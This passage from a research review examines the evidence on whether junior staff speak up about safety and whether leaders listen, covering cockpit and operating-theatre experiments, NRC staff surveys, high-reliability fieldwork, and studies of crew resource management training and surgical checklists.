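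This is a large effect for something that takes a surgeon almost no effort. But the trial compared a welcoming surgeon with an unwelcoming one, so it does not measure how much an invitation adds when the surgeon would otherwise be neutral. The students were also at the bottom of the hierarchy and had not worked with the surgeon before. The captain at Lubbock had also invited correction at the start of the trip, and his first officer still deferred to him.

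In *We Can Do It!* (2018), Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues studied teams of more experienced hospital staff in simulated emergencies. They found that people spoke up more when leaders used inclusive language, such as saying "we" or asking for others' views. This is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial, because leaders who talk this way may differ in other respects, and a team that speaks freely may prompt its leader to say "we".

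### Worried people who say nothing

In a cockpit or an operating theatre, it is hard to know whether someone who stayed silent was worried. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, designed a laboratory test that measures both worry and speech. A research assistant prepares to walk across a raised wooden plank that looks too weak to hold them. The participant can prevent the apparent danger only by saying something. The researchers record what the participant says and how dangerous the participant thought the plank was.

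The three studies had 129, 69 and 75 participants. In all three, participants' reports of how they spoke up did not match what the researchers observed. Some participants were worried but stayed silent. Changing how risky the plank seemed changed how people behaved, which suggests silence depends partly on how serious a person thinks the danger is.

*The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) describes a later experiment with 404 people that tested three ways of getting them to say more: making the hazard more obvious, making it clear who was responsible for safety, and encouraging people to speak. The researchers also no longer classed responses simply as speech or silence, since someone might give information about the plank, ask a question about it, urge caution, tell the assistant not to cross, or only hint at the danger. They use the term "muted safety voice" for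 people who are worried but say little about it.

The three measures helped only at particular stages of the hazard, only among people who were already worried, and only with speech that conveyed or sought knowledge. Encouraging people to speak therefore does nothing for those who have not seen the danger. Among those who have, it may bring more facts and questions without leading more of them to say "stop". That could still be valuable if the leader knows how to use the information.

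An employer can make speaking up a written duty. Besco quotes a rule, in American Airlines' manual for more than 25 years, that required first officers to tell the captain whenever they thought the aircraft was in jeopardy. The captain could ignore the advice, but the airline still held the first officer responsible for offering it, however often the captain had ignored it before. Besco thought the rule protected first officers from reprisals and prevented captains from ordering them to be quiet.

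The plank studies are unusual for research on authority because the assistant is not the participant's boss. Participants may have assumed that researchers would not use a dangerous plank, much as a first officer assumes that a captain has his reasons. If they stayed silent because they trusted someone else's expertise, a friendlier boss would not necessarily get people to speak up.

### Leaders who feel powerful

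Tost, Gino and Larrick studied the listener's side in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), which reported four experiments on how feeling powerful affects people's use of advice when they make judgments. People who felt powerful gave advice less weight. More importantly, they gave an expert's advice no more weight than a novice's, whereas people who did not feel powerful relied more on the expert.

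Tost and her colleagues attributed this partly to powerful participants' confidence and partly to their competitiveness, as if taking advice meant losing to the adviser. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, they again gave more weight to the experts' advice.

Non-technical leaders have to rely on knowing which engineer is the expert, and the feeling of power that comes with the job may make them worse at using that knowledge. However, the participants were not chief executives, and feeling powerful in a laboratory may affect people differently from holding power for years.

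### Feigned danger and temporary teams

These experiments can isolate a cause, which accident records cannot. When only the surgeon's manner differs between two randomly chosen groups, any difference in what students say must come from that manner or from chance. But the effect may not be the same size at work.

People in a simulator don't expect to die, so these experiments may underestimate or exaggerate how much people defer in real danger. Driskell and Salas, who also worked on the status experiment, set out two opposing ideas about how stress affects groups. It might concentrate decisions at the top, or it might make people of both high and low status more receptive to information from others. The accident transcripts that Noort and colleagues studied are a partial check, since the danger there was real. Somebody nearly always spoke up, though often too late.

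The team members in these experiments are often strangers, and the researchers measure their behaviour over minutes. This is less of a limitation for applying the findings to airline pilots, who also fly with people they have just met, than to an engineer who has worked for the same manager for years. A student who corrects a surgeon in a simulation does not need a reference from that surgeon. Experiments also cannot easily reproduce what happens when a leader has repeatedly dismissed the same person's concerns.

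Finally, in most of these experiments the leader is wrong by design, so speaking up is always right and a good listener is one who gives way. To test the skill a non-technical leader needs, researchers would have to give leaders a mix of sound and unsound objections on a subject they did not understand, and measure how well the leaders told them apart. The advice experiments come closest because they varied whether the adviser was an expert, but they told participants which advisers were experts.

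## What surveys and field studies show

In most experiments on speaking up, participants leave within hours and don't have to deal with one another again. To learn what happens in jobs people hold for years, researchers survey people or watch them work.

### What aircrew remember

In an often-cited survey of 249 British airline pilots, nearly 40 per cent of the first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Some wanted to avoid conflict, and some deferred to the captain's experience and authority. The Flight Safety Foundation took the figure from the NTSB's report on the Lubbock crash.

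The NTSB dated the survey to 1992, but it may be older, because the NTSB's footnote cites a paper by J. Wheale in the proceedings of a Dublin symposium held in October 1983. If the earlier date is right, few of these first officers could have had CRM training, which United had introduced only two years before. The figure is also a poor measure of how often first officers keep quiet, because someone who had held back twice in ten years would count the same as someone who did it every week.

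For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 captains, first officers, flight attendants and pursers (who lead the cabin crew) at a European airline. Respondents said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations they recalled in which safety called for it. Captains had stayed silent least often, and first officers and pursers most often. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of damaging a relationship or being punished, a feeling that speaking up would do no good, and lack of time.

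Rank alone does not explain silence, since pursers did not speak up more than the flight attendants they supervise. Pursers and first officers both work directly under the captain, so more of their concerns may have been about something the captain was doing. Even captains, who have no superior on board to fear, sometimes said nothing, which suggests that keeping on good terms with colleagues matters as well as rank.

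These rates depend on memory and candour. *Speaking up to prevent harm*, a review of 48 articles on safety voice by Noort, Reader and Gillespie, warned that anonymous surveys may exaggerate how often people speak up, because respondents feel they ought to have done so and risk little by claiming they did. Memory could bias the results the other way, since a first officer may forget a remark that the captain acted on at once but remember for years the time he said nothing and regretted it.

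In *Culture at Work in Aviation and Medicine* (1998), Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt compared how pilots in different countries answered the same questions about command, teamwork and stress. Pilots from countries with high power distance were more likely to accept an autocratic captain and less likely to think that juniors should question the captain. Pilots everywhere were proud of their work, and many denied that stress or tiredness would affect their judgement. Merritt later analysed answers from 9,400 male pilots in 19 countries and found broadly the same national differences in power distance that Hofstede had measured among IBM employees.

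National differences in attitude therefore seem real, but Fischer and Orasanu's experiments and the accident recordings both suggest that these differences poorly predict what pilots say in the cockpit.

### What NRC staff think of their own dissent processes

Every few years, the NRC's inspector general has a contractor survey the agency's whole staff. The results show how much a technically expert workforce trusts formal dissent processes that seem sound as written.

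According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013), a contractor invited 3,755 people to take part in September 2012, and 2,981 (79 per cent) did. The contractor grouped the questions under 20 headings and scored each heading by its average share of favourable answers. The processes for non-concurrence and differing professional opinions scored lowest, at 59 per cent. Their score was 86 per cent among senior managers but 55 per cent among staff who supervised nobody, the group most likely to need them.

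Even the 59 per cent figure is probably too favourable, because the questions under that heading included whether people had heard of the processes. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that about 91 per cent had. Dave Lochbaum ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Only a slight majority of staff thought the differing professional opinions process was effective, and 61 per cent agreed that people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

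The NRC (2014) stressed that only 15 per cent of staff would be unwilling to submit a differing professional opinion, but it also acknowledged that 18 per cent thought submitting one could affect their careers and another 46 per cent were unsure. The remaining third or so thought it was safe. It was reasonable to be unsure, since staff had filed only 28 such opinions since 2004 and most employees had probably never worked with anyone who had filed one.

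### How the figures changed in the retelling

The NRC's account and Lochbaum's 2015 article both give 15 per cent as the share of staff who would not use the process. Lochbaum (2017) reversed this in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, writing that only 15 per cent would be willing to use it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' (2017) summary of his report repeats the claim.

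He also wrote that 39 per cent of staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. The figure almost certainly comes from subtracting from 100 the 61 per cent who agreed with the statement about the chain of command. That statement did not mention supervisors, and the remaining 39 per cent includes people who had no opinion.

According to Lochbaum, 22 per cent of those who had submitted differing professional opinions were then excluded from work activities, and 22 per cent were moved to other jobs. Each figure probably represents two people, because the NRC surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and six had received an award. Because the survey covered only people who had stayed, it missed anyone the experience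 had driven out.

Lochbaum reported that 75 per cent of people who used non-concurrence thought it had hurt their performance appraisals, 63 per cent had been excluded from work and 25 per cent had been verbally abused by managers. He did not say how many people had answered, and eight would be enough to produce all three percentages. The NRC (2014) conceded that some users felt they had faced negative consequences. It published the findings on the evening after Senator Edward Markey cited them at a hearing, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Markey said a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff of systematic retaliation.

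Lochbaum also reports that 53 per cent of staff thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. Survey designers ask about co-workers because people are reluctant to admit that they would stay silent themselves. Respondents may answer more candidly this way, but they are guessing about other people.

With these corrections, Lochbaum's main argument is weaker but still worth taking seriously. He pointed out that the NRC steps in when fairly few workers at a nuclear plant fear retaliation. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7 per cent of workers said they could not raise concerns without that fear. In 2015, 13 per cent of the NRC's own staff said they could not report a suspected breach of law or regulations without fear of reprisal. The questions were different, so the percentages do not show that the NRC was worse. But the agency would have had trouble explaining why the plant's result deserved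 attention and its own did not.

Surveys about fear of speaking up also don't measure whether anyone listens. As the Davis-Besse case had shown, people at a plant can feel free to raise concerns and still be ignored.

### What staff said in person

After the 2009 survey, the NRC's Region IV office in Arlington, Texas, held a focus group to find out the reasons for the answers. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, published extracts he had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One employee described the unwritten policy on non-concurrence as "you will not — not concur". Another thought that filing a differing professional opinion and losing would leave a black mark.

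Several employees had used the agency's open-door policy to tell a senior manager about a problem with their supervisor. In each case the supervisor promptly confronted them, apparently because the manager had passed on their names. The policy let employees bypass their supervisor, but it relied on the manager to keep their names confidential.

The next survey supported what the focus group participants had said, although such groups may attract people with grievances. Region IV's score for the dissent processes fell by 12 points between 2009 and 2012, while the agency-wide score fell by two. The participants had predicted that the 2009 survey would lead to little change.

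### Later results

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found in 2015 that staff still worried about the consequences of using either process. In a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions, every response reported exclusion from work and lost chances of advancement, according to Utility Dive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* acknowledges that the figures alone could describe one person, but adds that more than one submitter privately told its author they had reported bad consequences in the survey.

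Opinion across the agency had worsened by February 2020. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) received replies from 2,132 of 2,802 employees, or 76 per cent. Scores fell in every category comparable with 2015, and the overall decline was the steepest in seven surveys. The score for the dissent processes fell less than most, but this was one of four categories out of 13 without a majority of favourable answers.

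A score below half is not necessarily bad, since the quality of work category also scored below half and was still nine points above the average for US employers. The dissent processes have no such benchmark because the questions about them are specific to the NRC. The comparison between ranks is more informative, and staff without supervisory duties again rated the processes markedly lower than managers did. Most staff still felt comfortable disagreeing with their co-workers, which suggests that the difficulty was in disagreeing with people above them.

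In interviews before the survey, some leaders said that tighter schedules had replaced fear of reprisal as the main worry about differing views. The NRC has since set much shorter deadlines for dissent and lost hundreds of experienced employees, so the 2020 answers don't describe the agency as it is now. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned the scale of the NRC's rewriting of its regulations and requested non-concurrences filed by its staff. Unlike an opinion survey, those documents could show how managers answered particular objections.

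### What observers saw on aircraft carriers

The Berkeley researchers who introduced the idea of the high-reliability organisation (HRO) watched people at work. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described two US Navy carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Aircraft took off and landed within a minute or so of one another on a crowded deck, near fuel and weapons. Most of the crew were very young, and many would soon leave for other postings.

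Although the Navy's ranks are about as formal as any in working life, the researchers found that the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had both the right and the duty to halt flight operations, without asking a superior, if they saw a danger. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they would not punish the sailor for being wrong.

Weick and Sutcliffe retell a story about a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the ship diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day, the seaman's superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck. This showed the rest of the crew that they would be commended for admitting their own mistakes, even when doing so caused great inconvenience.

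In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini explained how this fits with military rank. In quiet periods, orders pass down the ranks and people follow standard procedures. When the tempo rises, perhaps because many aircraft are returning low on fuel, authority moves to whoever has the skill the situation demands, so a senior officer may follow the lead of an enlisted specialist. Once the aircraft are down, the ordinary hierarchy returns. For emergencies such as a fire on deck, the crew switches to roles it has already assigned and rehearsed.

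An officer who doesn't understand the machinery that stops a landing aircraft can rely on a specialist who does. The Navy has already trained and tested the specialist, and the officer has seen the specialist do the job many times, so nobody has to work out who the expert is during a landing. A chief executive facing two engineers who disagree may have no such record to judge them by.

### Diablo Canyon

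The group also studied Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, where most decisions took much longer. In *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), Paul Schulman described how departments had overlapping responsibilities, so a change to the plant or its procedures usually needed the agreement of several of them. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff had different ideas about how the plant worked and what might go wrong. Schulman called this variety "conceptual slack" and thought it made the plant safer, because no single department fully understood the reactor.

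Here, people with relevant knowledge influenced decisions through argument and their power to hold things up, rather than by temporarily taking command. This is closer to what a non-technical leader needs, since differences between departments can expose a weak assumption that the leader would miss. But the method is slow, and if the departments still disagree, somebody has to choose between them.

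### From observation to principle

Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew on this fieldwork in a 1999 paper that listed five habits of such organisations. They called the fifth "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organisation lets decisions move around. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe replaced it with deference to expertise. The other four are preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, and commitment to resilience, which means recovering quickly when something goes wrong.

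"Deference to expertise" is easy to remember and to teach in a management course, but it leaves out much of what the Berkeley group saw. On the carriers, authority moved temporarily among people whose qualifications were known, and then went back. A company that just tells its managers to listen to experts has adopted the principle without the training and testing that made it workable.

The fieldworkers could watch both the warning and the response, which surveys cannot do, but their choice of organisations was a weakness. Roberts suggested that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times and did not. Researchers who start from that definition study successes. Because the fieldworkers had no matched group of carriers or reactors with bad records, they could not tell whether organisations that later had disasters had the same habits.

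Davis-Besse shows how easily this could mislead. According to Lochbaum, the NRC regarded it as the safest plant in its region, if not in the country, before workers found the hole in its reactor head. A researcher looking for a model plant in 2000 might well have chosen it.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow started from the accident at Three Mile Island and argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, though it may take a long time. He was describing systems that are both complex, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

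Perrow also saw a contradiction in managing such systems. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when failures combine in unforeseen ways, but tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience to procedure. He thought no organisation could do both. The Berkeley group's observations directly challenge this, because carrier crews seemed to manage it by switching between the two.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses in the archives, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm, which set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered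 the order to take off instead of the sabotage alarm. Pilots in fighters armed with nuclear weapons believed that war had begun and were heading for the runway when an officer drove towards them, flashing his lights to stop them.

Here a system intended to protect the bases had created a new danger. Sagan argued more generally that backups and alarms make a system more complicated, and that people may take less care when they expect a backup to catch their mistakes. He also argued that organisations have strong reasons to hide near misses, because admitting one invites blame. Outsiders then see a clean record and credit it to good management. This point is the most damaging to the HRO research, because researchers chose those organisations for their clean records.

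La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had set out to describe how some organisations did so much better than expected, and had never claimed that good management could eliminate accidents. If we accept this, much of the disagreement disappears, because an organisation might make disasters ten times rarer, as the Berkeley group would hope, and still have one eventually, as Perrow predicted.

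The remaining disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. A long run without accidents does not refute Perrow, who can answer that the accident has yet to come. When an admired organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation. A fair test would require choosing organisations and rating their habits before anyone knew which would fail. Serious accidents are so rare that such a test might take decades.

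Nancy Leveson, an engineer, and her colleagues criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They objected that HRO researchers treat reliability and safety as the same thing. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still cause a disaster. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, most likely because the legs jolted as they unfolded and the software mistook the jolt for touchdown and shut off the engines. The sensors and the software had probably worked as specified. Leveson and her colleagues also doubted that aircraft carriers were as tightly coupled as the Berkeley group supposed, since in peacetime a carrier can usually suspend flights when conditions are bad.

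The complaint about reliability is partly about terminology, because the Berkeley group used "reliability" to mean avoiding catastrophes. A more fundamental objection is that people on the spot may each make a sensible decision based on what they can see, and the decisions may still be disastrous in combination. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The units involved had each adapted their procedures to suit their own work, and nobody had made sure that the procedures still fitted together. Deferring to the local expert would not have helped, because no local expert could see the whole operation.

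The carriers suggest a partial answer. Like a first officer calling for a go-around, a sailor on deck could only stop operations. Officers who could see more of the operation then decided when to resume. An organisation can therefore let far more people stop work than it would trust to decide to go ahead, as long as stopping is reasonably safe.

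## Whether training people to challenge has worked in airlines and hospitals

Airlines have taught crew resource management (CRM) since 1981, and hospitals later copied them. Field studies can describe organisations where people readily correct one another, but they cannot show whether a course can create that habit. Researchers can test a course more directly than a culture by comparing people before and after it, or people who took it with people who didn't.

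Most evaluators of CRM sort their evidence into four levels devised by Donald Kirkpatrick, an American training specialist. The lowest level covers whether participants liked the course, and the second covers what they learned, including any change in attitudes. The third covers whether they behave differently at work or in a simulator. The highest covers effects on the whole organisation, which for CRM means fewer accidents. A course can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A first officer might enjoy the course, pass the test and speak up in the simulator, where the instructor expects it, but hesitate a year later when flying with a captain who dislikes interruptions.

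### What pilots gain from the course

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published evaluations of crew resource management (CRM) training in aviation. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as it recommended. The reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer, partly because many evaluators had measured only some of these four outcomes.

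O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, pooled the results of the 16 studies that met their criteria. Participants reacted favourably, and the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. By convention, an effect is medium if the average trained person scores half a standard deviation above the average untrained person. It is large if the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average trained pilot above about 79 per cent of untrained ones.

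*Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine, nuclear power, shipping and offshore oil, and found less consistent results. Participants still liked the training, but its effects on learning and behaviour varied, even within a single industry. The review again could not establish whether the training improved safety.

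The gains may also fade. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) cites one study in which airline pilots' attitudes slipped back over time, and another in which this happened even among pilots who took refresher courses. Earlier evaluations of the US Navy's training had tested aviators only immediately afterwards.

CRM results are also hard to apply to challenge because the training covers much else. Assertiveness is only one of the seven skills the Navy teaches, so a crew can improve its average score by planning better, without its junior members becoming any quicker to correct the captain. A few studies are more specific. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of learning tools that hospitals might borrow, describes an American study in which aviation managers became more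 assertive after CRM training, though managers are not usually the people who need help to speak up. It also describes a New Zealand study in which flight attendants and pilots worked through emergencies together, which proved a particularly useful way to break down barriers between them.

### Whether the training prevents accidents

The US Navy introduced CRM in the late 1980s and now requires every aviator to take ground training and have an instructor assess their CRM skills in flight or in a simulator once a year. O'Connor and colleagues evaluated the programme on all four of Kirkpatrick's levels except behaviour.

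Of 51,570 survey responses from 2000 to 2008, about 83 per cent agreed that CRM was improving performance and safety. This slightly overstates support for the course, because 85 per cent of answers across the whole survey were just as favourable. On a short test of what the course teaches, aviators averaged 73 per cent. Nearly half answered wrongly on situation awareness, and nearly half on decision-making, the two areas in which the NTSB had found that airline crews most often left errors unchallenged. Most aviators accepted that juniors should be assertive with seniors. But although they recognised that other people perform worse in an emergency, they tended to believe that they themselves did not, which gave them less reason to welcome correction.

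The researchers then examined 238 serious accidents to the Navy's helicopters and tactical jets between 1997 and 2007. They found no sign of improvement, as the accident rate varied no more from year to year than chance would explain. CRM failures contributed to 69 per cent of the accidents, compared with 56 per cent in an earlier study of 1990 to 1996.

This is only weak evidence against CRM, because the Navy trained everyone throughout those years and hardly changed the course. Training that prevented a third of accidents every year would also have left the rate flat. The rise from 56 to 69 per cent is ambiguous too. Investigators who have learned to look for CRM failures may find more of them, and when mechanical failures become rarer, human failures make up a larger share of the remaining accidents. O'Connor and colleagues also point out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed how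 aviators trained, and that the Navy was introducing new aircraft.

An untrained group would have helped, but the researchers thought it unethical to withhold the training and very unlikely that the Navy would agree. Studies of airlines have the same problem, since regulations require airlines to teach CRM. Even with an untrained group, a comparison would take a very long time because accidents are so rare. Suppose untrained airline crews have one serious accident per million flights, and training halves that. Researchers would need roughly 45 million flights by each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

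Airline accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1981, but comparing the rates before and after that year cannot isolate the effect of CRM, because airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better simulators and alarms that warn of high ground. The before-and-after comparison of cockpit recordings had the same problem. The case that CRM prevents accidents therefore depends on an inference. The training changes how crews behave, at least for a while, and crews who behave that way should crash less often. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of the benefit.

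### Taking CRM into hospitals

Hospitals have made the largest attempt to use CRM outside aviation, and deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to count. A surgeon, like a captain, is an expert in charge of a small team and can usually check an objection on the spot. If a nurse says that the patient takes blood thinners, the surgeon can look at the notes. Evidence from hospitals can therefore show whether challenge training works in another profession, but not whether it helps a leader who cannot judge the objection.

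At the lower levels, the results resemble those from aviation. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute care. Staff rated the training 4.25 out of 5. It had a large effect on knowledge (1.05 standard deviations) and on behaviour (1.25), but only a small one on attitudes (0.22). There was not enough evidence to say whether patients did better or whether the gains lasted.

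The large effect on behaviour calls for some caution. Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, considered the hospital evidence on behaviour inconclusive because study designs were weak and researchers seldom watched staff at work. Stronger designs are possible. In a randomised simulation reported in *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions*, Haffner, Mahling and colleagues (2017) found that a brief CRM course made participants better at noticing that someone was resuscitating a patient badly. CRM training also has no agreed definition. *From aviation to healthcare*, a Science Trends summary of a review of 61 studies, warns that two hospital teams may learn quite different things under the name of CRM.

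### Three studies of deaths after surgery

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals that had adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks, according to *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014).

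The study compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist and had no control group, so its results could not separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements over the same period. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that deaths fell even though teams did not complete every item. This started a debate about whether the checklist itself or the change in culture that came with it had saved lives.

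The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, tried something closer to airline training. Neily, Mills and colleagues studied 108 of its hospitals in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010). Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use checklists to guide a briefing before each operation and a discussion afterwards of what had gone well or badly. For the next year, the trainers interviewed and coached each hospital's team by telephone every quarter.

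Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 per cent in the 74 hospitals that had taken the training and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet taken it. Mortality fell by about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 operations with each additional quarter of the programme. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that complications also fell.

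Surgical checklists had disappointing results in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach and colleagues compared three-month periods before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 100,000 operations before and a similar number after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain either change. No single hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

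| Study | What hospitals introduced | Comparison | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | WHO checklist, 8 hospitals | Same hospitals earlier | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Neily and colleagues | Team training and briefings, 74 hospitals | 34 hospitals not yet trained, where deaths went from 1.5% to 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Checklist with compulsory reporting, 101 hospitals | Same hospitals earlier | 0.71% | 0.65% |

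### Paperwork and practice

One explanation for Ontario's result is that staff filled in the form without changing how they worked. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Audits elsewhere have found much lower figures. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff left the checklist blank in 38 per cent of emergency operations and paused before the incision in only 67 per cent. Conditions there differ greatly from Ontario's, but the audit suggests that hospitals' own reports may overstate how fully staff use the checklist.

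A checklist can also come with more power for junior staff. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes Peter Pronovost's earlier campaign against bloodstream infections in intensive care units, which cut them from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. Staff there could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies, whereas Ontario's rule was about reporting. A nurse who can halt a procedure is harder to ignore than one who only ticks a box, but Pronovost had no control group either, so his results don't prove that this stop authority made the difference.

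Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies that matched the original WHO results had added team training or a wider set of checklists. This fits the paperwork explanation, but two of their findings don't. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had run an educational programme or special intervention, although it may have been much less than a day's training and a year's coaching. And hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the more willing ones, did no better than those that adopted it later.

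The Ontario researchers may also have counted deaths too soon. Their count covered the period between three and six months after each hospital began, while the VHA coached its teams for a year.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk. Three-fifths of them did not stay overnight, and a fifth were having eye operations, so their death rate before the checklist was introduced was already lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues reported after theirs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a drop that could again be due to chance.

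### How much the veterans' hospitals prove

The VHA study has the best design of the three because it had a control group. The untrained hospitals had a 7 per cent fall, and in a simple before-and-after study a fall like that would have looked like an effect of the training.

However, the VHA did not randomise the order of training. It asked regional directors to rank the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, and the readier hospitals may already have been improving. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the larger fall could be a return to normal after a bad year. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between the two falls, 18 and 7 per cent, about one time in seven.

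Neily and colleagues tried to correct for the uneven start by comparing hospitals with similar death rates, complication rates, size and complexity. The decline was then about 50% larger in the trained hospitals than in the untrained ones, and the difference was now unlikely to be due to chance. This matching reduces the concern about starting death rates, but it cannot correct for readiness, which the researchers did not measure. The periods also differ slightly, because the untrained hospitals' figures run from 2006 to 2007, while 32 of the 74 trained hospitals were followed from 2007 to 2008. The VHA was going to spread the training over two years anyway, so it could have removed most of these doubts with little extra effort by randomizing the order in which hospitals were trained.

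The VHA and Ontario results also conflict less than they seem to. Deaths in the VHA's trained hospitals fell by about 12 per cent relative to the untrained ones. In Ontario, the odds of dying fell by 9 per cent, with a margin of error from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The Ontario data therefore make it very unlikely that a checklist in ordinary use nearly halves deaths, as happened in the eight WHO hospitals, but they are compatible with either a benefit about as large as the VHA's or no benefit. A modest benefit seems the most likely reading of the two studies together. At the VHA's starting death rate, a 12 per cent fall would save about two lives per 1,000 operations, a large benefit for a day's training and some telephone calls.

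It is unclear whether challenge saved those lives. In *Team Training Slashes Surgical Morbidity, Study Says*, Guilford-Blake (2010) reports that one of the VHA study's researchers credited better communication. But the examples hospitals gave of harm avoided were mostly things that came up in briefings, such as a missing implant or a patient taking blood thinners, which a surgeon has no reason to resent hearing about. Only 47 per cent of the trained hospitals said that communication among theatre staff had improved, and the researchers did not record how often a nurse corrected a surgeon or what the surgeon did next. Briefings may have worked mainly by giving everyone a routine moment to mention what they knew, which would reduce the need for challenge.

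### Hospitals that copy high-reliability organisations

Some hospitals have gone beyond a single training course and tried to adopt the habits that Weick and Sutcliffe drew from aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online essay, describes a report on one such programme, in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The hospital defined these as departures from the standard of care that reached a patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. The essay calls the result hard to believe and raises the worry that the definition was vague enough for staff to meet the target without making care safer.

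How the hospital collected its figures is at least as worrying. Its risk specialists learned of an event only when somebody reported it. The hospital did not formally train doctors to file reports, and most of them told a nurse, who filed the report for them. Zero reports could mean that nobody was seriously harmed or that people had stopped reporting harm. A programme that persuaded staff to speak up would probably raise the number of reported events at first, so its early results would look worse than those of a hospital where everyone kept quiet. Reviewing a random sample of patients' records would be a better test, because it would find harm that nobody had reported.

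## Organisations where managers rule on engineers' objections

Unlike captains and surgeons, managers at NASA and Boeing have had to rule on objections they could not check on the spot, such as a warning about how a rubber seal behaves in the cold. Many of them had trained as engineers, but they lacked technical expertise on the specific questions they had to decide.

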